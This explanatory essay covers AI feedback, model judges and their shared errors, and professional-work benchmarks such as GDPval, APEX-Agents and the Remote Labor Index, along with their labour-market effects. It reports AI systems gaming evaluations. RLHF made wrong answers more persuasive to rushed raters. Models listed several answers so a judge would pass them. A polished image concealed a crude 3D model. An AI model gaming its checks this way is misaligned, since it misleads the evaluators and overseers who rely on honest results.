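In 2023, researchers at Google used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to summarize text. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for a model trained on human labels, so the AI labels worked almost as well.

AI labels are now common. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources. More than 99% contained prompts or answers written by models, and models had also labelled many of them.

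A developer can change a principle by editing a sentence, which is much quicker than retraining a group of raters. But a principle only sets the criterion for the model's choices. An instruction to prefer the safer medical advice is of little use if the model can't identify which advice is safer.

### Pointing out errors to a rater

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) writes critiques for raters to read, but doesn't replace the raters. To train it, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had just found it. Because the researchers knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had caught them. According to OpenAI, people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time.

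CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Having a person work with it reduced the false reports but left the number of real bugs found about the same. Similar models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators in a hurry. Critiques written by a model could help with this, but the rater still has to decide whether each critique is right, and a model trained to write critiques that people like may learn to write convincing false ones.

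### Rubrics that models write and repair

Models can also write rubrics. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics from a model that could see reference answers worked about as well as physicians' rubrics. The reference answer supplies the facts. Without one, the model has to work out what a good answer contains and may leave something out. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, a rubric that only checks for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that also says Paris is in Asia.

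Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. One copy of a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and another confirms the fault. A third rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a fourth checks that the rewrite has kept the sound criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

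On pairs of answers with a known winner, rubrics that a model wrote in one go gave the winner a higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Looking for gaps without writing out the faulty answers reached only 71.7%. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

A single small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, so any fault it couldn't detect would stay in them. Such a fault matters more when an answer calls ibuprofen safe from birth, as in the earlier example, than when the question is about the capital of France. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and chat, but not clinical or legal work. A paediatrician might contribute more by writing plausible but dangerous answers for the repair process than by writing rubrics from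 scratch.

### How closely model judges match experts

Some of these methods depend on a model judge, which evaluates other models' answers. The best judges do well when measured by average scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the combined scores of a jury of models matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel's did. However, the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

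How well a model agrees with expert raters can depend on the criterion. Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as physicians who had rated answers to patients' questions. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed less well on whether an answer communicated risks. Instructions to rate one sentence at a time made the physicians much more consistent about correctness but helped GPT-4o less. Bologna and colleagues recommend using such a model to supplement experts rather than replace them.

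Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, studied second opinions on difficult hospital cases. Six physicians scored model-written reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers then searched automatically for the instructions that brought the scores of a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, closest to the physicians' scores on each criterion. The table shows how far the judge's scores were from the physicians' on cases that the search had not used.

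| Criterion | Average error before the search | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible causes) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Use of the available data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Priority given to each problem | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
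| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Better instructions nearly halved the judge's error on facts and management but did not reduce it on safety or the final conclusion. On the final conclusion, the judge would have done better by giving every report 1.5 without reading it, since that score can never be off by more than 1.5 points. The figures come from a small sample and may include a penalty for reports the judge failed to score. Still, the judge was given the correct diagnosis when scoring the final conclusion, which should have made the task easier.

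Bokov and colleagues also summarise earlier studies that found a similar pattern. Croxford and colleagues (2025) found high agreement between models and people on clinical summaries, a fairly narrow task. Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Shi and colleagues (2026) studied real cases and found that ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

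Judges can also be too generous. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had six medical experts mark models' answers as correct or incorrect. The experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could all see the official answer. Agreement between the judge and the experts had a kappa of 0.649, compared with 0.921 among the experts. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the experts' figure comes from a small set of control questions and leaves out one expert who disagreed with the rest.

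The judge appears to have passed 270 of the 743 answers and the experts 220. Combined with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge and the experts disagreed on about 116 answers, and that the experts failed about 83 of the answers the judge passed, or roughly three in ten. A senior physician who reviewed 74 disagreements found answers with medical terms that don't exist, including hybrids of Polish and English, and answers that added a mistake to an otherwise correct reply. The judge tended to look for overlap with the official answer and miss errors elsewhere.

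### Spotting what an answer leaves out

Omissions are especially difficult for model judges. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could judge if a reply to a patient was complete. It used two datasets, one from HealthBench and one of 540 replies to questions about pregnancy and young people's mental health, in which clinicians had marked omissions and how dangerous they were.

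One study measured how often a model acting as a judge would score a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%. The judges reached between 49% and 56% on the first dataset and at most 66% on HealthBench, and a model with extra biomedical training did no better than the others. Giving the judges examples made them call more replies incomplete but did not help them identify which replies were incomplete. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

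Even when a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who compared only the verdicts would count this case as a success, but a model trained on the judge's reasons would learn to add the list and not the warning.

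These results are consistent with the high agreement that OpenAI reported for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 checked answers against criteria that physicians had written. Checking an answer for a stated item is much easier than noticing that an unstated one is missing, and the physicians had already done the harder part by writing the criteria.

### Agreeing with experts while sharing an error

The noise ceiling, the limit that experts' own disagreements place on any judge's measured agreement, makes it tempting to accept a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. But the judge's mistakes may be of a different kind. Suppose experts mark answers as safe or unsafe, and each is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

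0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a model judge marks every answer correctly except those that overlook a certain drug interaction, which it always passes. If a tenth of the answers have this fault, the judge also agrees with an expert 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

| | Agreement with an expert | Right on answers with the fault | Right on all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 82% | 90% | 90% |
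| Model judge | 82% | 0% | 100% |

A vote among three experts would catch the fault 97% of the time, whereas three copies of the judge would never catch it. Reinforcement learning may make the fault more common, because answers that have it lose no reward. If the share of answers with the fault grew from 10% to 40%, the judge's accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%, and the developer would see no change in the scores.

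Using judges from different companies helps only if their errors differ. When Gehrmann had models judge whether summaries were supported by their sources, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time. The earlier estimate for the best of these models was about 85% accuracy, and two judges that accurate would agree only about 75% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The models must have shared many of their errors, or both used a definition of "supported" that the raters didn't.

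Juries have the same weakness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges assessed whether answers were suitably uncertain when facts about a case were missing. All four were more permissive than the stricter clinician, so a majority vote could not correct the bias. Accepting an answer only when all four approved looked better, but the comparison covered only 50 answers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. A jury of three models agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, and its best member alone reached 0.75. The jury's agreement was highest (0.97) on whether the reply failed to refer the user for help and lowest (0.34) on whether it embellished.

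An overall agreement figure can also hide a category that model judges never use. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three models reviewed 95 simulated emergency consultations in which a patient put pressure on an AI assistant. The panel agreed almost perfectly with both physicians on whether the assistant had given in (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). But the physicians judged that the assistant had avoided the issue in 5% and 11% of cases, while the panel never chose that category. The panel also classed more refusals as appropriate than either physician did, so it may have counted some evasive replies as appropriate refusals.

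Model judges aren't always lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury mostly gave lower scores than clinicians did. Its scores were within one point of theirs 79% to 93% of the time, least often on clinical safety. Agreement within one point is a weak test of bias, because a judge that always scored exactly one point too high would agree 100% of the time. A developer also needs to know whether the judge scores too high or too low, and on what kinds of answers.

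### Paying people only for the hard cases

If a model can label the easy cases, a developer can save its raters for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) tried this on two public sets of comparisons, one of conversations and one of Reddit summaries. They had GPT-4o label all the pairs and trained a reward model on its labels. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label.

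GPT-4o's labels were usually right when the reward model's scores strongly supported them and usually wrong when the scores strongly contradicted them, so the method automatically reversed those in the second group. People labelled pairs from the next most doubtful group. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these human labels, each counted several times, and on the GPT-4o labels most likely to be right, before repeating the process.

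When people labelled 6% of the conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without any human labels, the same procedure left accuracy at about 75%. The researchers also trained language models on the finished data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the fine-tuned model they had started from.

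| Who labelled the training data | Wins on conversations | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels did better than human labels alone, probably because the method also discarded many noisy labels. A developer who needs only 6% as many human labels could pay nearly 17 times as much for each one at the same total cost, which would easily cover the difference in pay between a crowdworker and a doctor.

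However, neither dataset required professional knowledge. The method looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it can miss consistent errors, a weakness that matters more in expert work. If GPT-4o consistently chose answers that overlook a drug interaction, the reward model would learn that preference and confidently agree with it, so those labels would be presumed right. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in that group, and only to find out whether the model has badly misunderstood the task. To catch a narrower error, the developer would also need experts to label a random sample of the group.

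Liu and colleagues used a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. Their raters checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled similar ones using the raters' verdicts as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, looked for cases it got wrong, and collected more like them. After eight rounds, they used language models and reward models to filter the remaining millions of pairs automatically. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the final 26 million pairs, or under 2%. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on this data outperformed all earlier open reward models, including some with 70 billion.

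That small share of human work produced most of the improvement. In a test of one round, filtering the data with models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic filtering did not work well enough, though they lacked the resources to run the newest reasoning models at that scale.

Raters also needed help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a model's notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The rules forbade raters from leaving the decision to an assistant. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, far less than a specialist would charge.

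Developers also need human labels to check whether a judge is reliable. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric Match* that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. Their method draws several random samples and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to that on the full dataset. Experts then label only that sample. This took 32.5% fewer labels than a random sample to estimate the judge's reliability equally well. Experts are still needed because other models can't reveal an error that they share with the judge.

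### Are weaker raters still useful?

Once a model judges better than a rater, the rater has nothing to offer if their job is to overrule the model. Suppose a model judge is right 90% of the time and a rater 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, the model is right three times out of four, so the developer should never take the rater's side on that evidence alone.

But their disagreements help find the model's errors. The model and the rater agree on 70% of items, and only 3.6% of those shared verdicts are wrong. On the other 30%, the model is wrong a quarter of the time. A developer who sent only the disputed items to a specialist could therefore catch three quarters of the model's errors, even though the rater is much less accurate than the model.

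This works only if the rater's mistakes are independent of the model's. A rater who consults the same model first will mostly repeat its errors, and the disagreements that should have exposed those errors will disappear. Developers therefore have a reason to collect the rater's own verdict before showing a model's critique. The critique can still help afterwards, as it did with CriticGPT.

In some fields, ordinary raters are already of little use as judges. Liu and colleagues found that models judged mathematics and code more efficiently and reliably than their own annotators did. They also found that some comparisons required specialist knowledge, and concluded that models with search tools were the only practical option for these unless they paid for experts.

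What it would mean to surpass a rater is less clear on questions of preference. A model may predict what most patients want from a reply better than any single rater can, but patients' own reactions still determine whether the prediction is right. If what patients want changes, the developer has to ask them again.

### Where a program can check the answer

Verifiable rewards avoid most of these problems because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if no mathematician could have found it, so a model can keep improving after it surpasses every available rater. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early demonstration in January 2025 with its model R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and no human-written examples of reasoning, raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

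Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by having its attempts checked in Lean, a proof-checking language, and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve instead used automatic scores to guide a search through programs written by models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. By late 2026 models were solving open research problems in mathematics. These results also depended on pretraining and other methods, so they don't measure the contribution of verifiable rewards alone.

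Even with automated checking, people have to decide what to check. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician has to make sure the statement captures the intended problem. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Similarly, a program can pass its tests without doing what the customer needed.

Most professional work has only partial checks of this kind.

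| Work | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Whether the totals add up | Whether a deduction would survive an audit |
| Contract | Whether defined terms match throughout | Whether a clause protects the client |
| Discharge letter | Whether the doses match the prescription | Whether this patient will understand the warning |
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether other programmers can maintain it |

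The data company Pareto estimates in *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* that about 90% of expert work depends on subjective judgment. Even in mathematics and code, it estimates that a program can check only about 20% of an expert's routine work. These figures are rough averages from its own projects in healthcare, law, accounting, software and data science, and Pareto has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells experts' judgment. It is plausible that programs can't check most expert work, but a rubric or a later outcome can make some of that work partly checkable.

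Forcing a task into a checkable form can also remove the part that needed an expert. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* reports that companies often add strict formatting and detailed requirements until a program can score the result. It also reports that dozens of projects meant to test expert reasoning ended up testing whether a model could follow instructions. A lawyer might start by asking whether a client should sign a lease and end up asking for a table of every clause that mentions termination. A model trained on the second task could get much better at finding clauses without getting any better at advising the client.

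## How much professional work can models now do?

The best models pass about four fifths of the tasks in a test written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. The best result so far on a collection of complete freelance projects is about one in six. Both tests consist of paid work done on a computer, so the gap between the scores depends largely on each test's definitions of a task and of success.

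| Test | Who set the tasks | Who judges the work | What counts as success | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations, for OpenAI | Other professionals, without knowing whose work is whose | Work at least as good as a professional's | About 71% (January 2026); 79% to 86% for later models, possibly on a different measure |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, for Mercor | A model using the experts' rubrics | Meeting every criterion | 82.4% (autumn 2026) |
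| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers, from jobs they had already done | Trained evaluators | Work a reasonable client would accept, at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| TasteVal | P-Zero Research | A scoring program | Matching the best expert's result with less computing | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency (October 2026) |

### GDPval: which piece of work is better?

OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A professional needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

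The scores come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work ties with or beats the professional's. The graders could sometimes guess which piece came from a model, since Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

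The best model scored 47.6% when OpenAI published the test in 2025. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, as Kourabi and Patel reported.

Two experts judging the same pair agree only 71% of the time, which makes these scores harder to read. If one piece in every pair really is better, the noise-ceiling calculation used earlier for physicians implies that each expert picks it about 82% of the time. If the model's work is better in a share t of the pairs, it wins this share of the verdicts:

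0.82 × t + 0.18 × (1 − t)

If experts misjudge 18% of pairs, a model that always did better work would win only 82% of the time, and one that never did would still win 18%. A score of 71% would mean that the model's work was better in a little over 80% of pairs. This calculation ignores ties, but it shows that experts' mistakes move scores towards 50%, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones.

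Some of the early failures had little to do with professional skill. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to check its files, in part by viewing them as images. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

Newer models score higher on the public tasks, but those scores may exaggerate their ability. On a leaderboard run by Mercor, five models from mid-2026 score between 79% and 86% on the original tasks and between 58% and 65% on Mercor's own held-out extension. A harder extension could explain the lower scores, but not why Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks (78.6%) and highest on the extension (65.3%). Perhaps developers had trained the other models more heavily on tasks like the public ones. Mercor's figures may not be win rates against professionals,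 so they may not be comparable with the series that reached 71% in January.

Other recent results only compare models with each other. Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5 by more than 100 Elo points on an adaptation called GDPval-AA v2, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Such a comparison helps a buyer choose between two models but doesn't show whether either can replace an accountant.

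### APEX-Agents: every criterion or nothing

Mercor built APEX-Agents from role-played companies of the kind described earlier. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days on each of 33 imaginary projects and left an average of 166 files per project (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Altogether, 256 experts worked on the test and wrote 480 tasks, each of which a model must complete using one project's files, email, chat and spreadsheets. In one short example, the model must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another.

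Each task has about four criteria, and the model passes only if it meets all of them. The judge, also a model, gave the same verdict as experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria, which fits the earlier finding that models are good at checking for an item someone has already written down.

The best score was 24.0% in January 2026, 49.6% by 9 June (Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026) and 68.6% in September. The newest leader, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 82.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points (Mercor's *APEX newsletter*).

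Better models explain only part of the rise, because Mercor changed the test in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had learned to give several answers to questions that had only one. The judge checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model could pass by listing it among wrong ones. A banker has to choose between the mean and the median and put one number in the deal's financial model. The new judge gives no credit for listing several answers, and some older models lost more than 20% of their score. Mercor also kept only 80 tasks per profession and had experts make sure that each had a single answer in the files. The clearer tasks raised scores overall. Mercor has also published the tasks, rubrics and ideal answers, so developers could have trained on them.

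A model that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt, so a bank that can't tell which attempts failed has to check them all. In September, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork an average of $41 for copies of work they had already done. On average, the original projects took 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

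Three trained evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. They use the freelancer's version as the reference, so the comparison, unlike GDPval's, isn't blind. Mazeika and colleagues considered rubrics but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Evaluators agree more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project is rejected. At launch, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

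By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, roughly double Opus 4.8's 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center's partner, Scale Labs, lists no later model on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, so the strongest models of December may do better. Part of the increase came from a more generous setup, in which Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $30 in the first round, and a second agent criticised its drafts as a demanding client would.

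The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it passed older models' projects at the same rate as people did, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude, but evaluators could only see this by opening the 3D file.

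### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

Research is a profession that AI developers particularly want to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of it, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested makes the decisions, and a separate coding agent, which is the same for every model, carries out the experiments. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and a program scores the final result on data the model hasn't seen.

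Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments. Some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two people attempted each problem, and the model was compared with the best attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient.

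On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Because there were so few problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, so most of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

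These problems suit models well because each is scored automatically and gives quick feedback. Someone had also already decided that the problems were worth solving, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The tests sample different kinds of work. Much of the Remote Labor Index is design, architecture, animation and audio, where a model has to operate graphical software and judge how something looks. Most APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer, and only 58 of the original 480 required a file. A score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle contracts at a law firm.

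The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, even though a small chance of error at each step adds up, as in the 30-step task described earlier. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Whether a project contains something the model can't do at all seems to matter more than the number of hours.

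Models do much better when a request supplies the context they need. GDPval's requests contain everything the worker needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to missing context, describing the Index's freelance briefs as underspecified. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Mazeika and colleagues checked each brief for completeness and asked the freelancers for missing material.

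The revised APEX-Agents gives better evidence on how models handle context. Mercor hid the preferences that determine each answer in emails, chats and spreadsheets, and noted in the instructions that models might find useful information there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on about 15%. When Kimi K3 searched, its pass rate was 29.7% higher.

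Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks also required the models to gather context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubrics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a later test of those two newer models and four others, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is one small organisation with its own habits, but its staff based the tasks on work they needed done.

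A model that averages 65% on a rubric may complete fewer than 65% of the tasks. When Mercor launched APEX-Agents, the best model met 39.5% of the criteria on average but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. Partial credit makes sense if a professional will finish the work; otherwise, the pass rate is the relevant measure.

Experts may also prefer work that a client would reject. In GDPval, a polished slide deck with one wrong figure can beat a plain deck with no errors, particularly if the expert misses the mistake. A client might reject the polished deck over that figure alone. Conversely, work that narrowly loses a comparison may still be usable.

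### The companies behind the tests

Mercor wrote APEX-Agents and the GDPval extension, and it sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. It also licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts (Mercor, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*). Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index and runs its evaluations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) worked with 14 data companies to make 206 tasks for GDPx, a newer test of fields such as chip design, biology and law. The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out in early November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*), and GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month.

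These interests could distort the results in either direction. A low score advertises the need for more expert data. But if the same people write the training tasks and the test, models get practice with the test's style of files and criteria, which could raise their scores more than it improves their performance on other firms' work. The tests are still useful, because few other organisations can call on hundreds of bankers and lawyers. But these conflicts of interest make Epoch's homemade tasks more valuable than their number suggests.

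### Nine tenths of working hours

Even an unbiased set of tests would leave out most of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A model matched the test questions to the tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matching questions. Only 924 tasks (about 5%), from 208 occupations, were covered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

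Test coverage is best in the fields where developers expect to earn the most. The tests cover five of the seven legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 in the family that includes doctors and nurses. Within law, they cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect those jobs about as much.

Mercor warns that its list of tests is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. The map also leaves out tests that the best models have already mastered, and tests like HealthBench that ask for advice instead of a finished piece of work. So a blank on the map may be a task that models do well, do badly or can't attempt, like lifting a patient. Mercor stands to profit from selling tasks that fill the blanks, but its basic point, that a score of 82% in three well-paid professions can't be extended to the rest of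 the workforce, seems right.

### Losing a task and losing a job

A model can be useful to a professional long before it can work alone. Suppose an expert first reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability w, the average time is:

time to review + (1 − w) × time to do the task alone

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to review a model's attempt, and does the task themselves if the attempt fails. A model that succeeds 71% of the time cuts the expert's average time to about three hours. A model that succeeds one time in five still saves a little, with an average of 6.6 hours, provided the expert catches every bad attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated savings this way for GDPval, and Kourabi and Patel take these savings as a sign that models will help experts before replacing them.

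Professionals also spend much of their week on things these tests don't cover. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that core activities took up 47% of their time. The rest went to meetings, administration, communication, learning and unproductive time. If a model took over every core activity, the other 53% would remain, so nobody's job would disappear entirely. But a department of ten could manage with five or six people, unless lower prices brought in more clients.

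Kourabi and Patel give radiology as an example of a job that has survived predictions that it would disappear. Image-reading models kept improving, but radiologists do much more than read scans.

Freelancers have less of this protection, because a contract is often a single task. In the largest 2026 study of the subject, Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently gave less weight to a freelancer's record once a chatbot could supply some of the skill.

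Beginners have lost the most work. Upwork's entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The data firm Vollna counted 32% fewer writing postings and 20% fewer translation postings in 2025. Postings can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, but Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

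Most projects in the Remote Labor Index fall within that price range, and models still fail at most of them. Part of the explanation is that writing and translation are easier for models than animation and 3D design. Clients may also settle for less than the professional standard when a model's work costs almost nothing. For example, if a café owner makes a mediocre poster with a chatbot instead of hiring a designer, the designer loses a job even though the model couldn't have done it as well.

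Other freelance work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. Huxiu's figures are less favorable, showing that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average income from each fell by 13%.

Freelance markets react quickly because clients can just stop posting jobs. Hospitals and law firms adjust more slowly, through hiring, and the law often requires a licensed person to take responsibility for the work. These figures are therefore at best an early sign of what may happen to salaried doctors and lawyers, and they can't show how many have lost work to AI.

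### Do the experts who train models run out of work?

In principle, contracted experts could teach a model their skill and then have no more training data to sell. The clearest evidence would be a data company's orders in one field before and after models mastered it, but the companies don't publish those figures. Programming is the best available case because models became good at it early. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel found that coding was still the field in greatest demand among buyers of training data, and that spending on photography, music and design was also rising.

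Demand seems to move to harder tasks within the same field. Developers replace tasks that their models usually pass, and Mercor needed its experts for three rounds of checks on APEX-Agents as scores rose. This helps a lawyer who can still find a model's mistakes, but not someone whose best tasks the model now passes. As fewer people can write hard enough tasks, total spending could rise while most contractors lose work.

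Reuse may also reduce demand. Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy a copied website once, for about $20,000, and use it again to train later models. If rubrics and role-played companies can be reused in the same way, developers won't need to pay again to teach later models the same skills. However, these materials are useful only while models still fail the tasks, and the best score on APEX-Agents more than tripled within a year.

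## Is the limit too little expert data, poor data or something else?

Some researchers think expert data largely determines how fast models improve, while others think models would improve almost as fast if developers let most of the experts go. Developers keep buying new expert tasks as their models master the old ones, but that doesn't prove the data determines the pace of progress. Researchers disagree partly because people use "data shortage" for four different problems.

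### Four kinds of shortage

Developers have already used much of the public text online for pretraining. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post sharing an essay of the same name, mentions in passing that developers may run out of public text between 2028 and 2031. Hired experts can't write enough to fill that gap. If 30,000 people each wrote 750 words (about 1,000 tokens) an hour for 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 60 billion tokens a year. Large models can train on hundreds of trillions, so this would add less than 0.1%.

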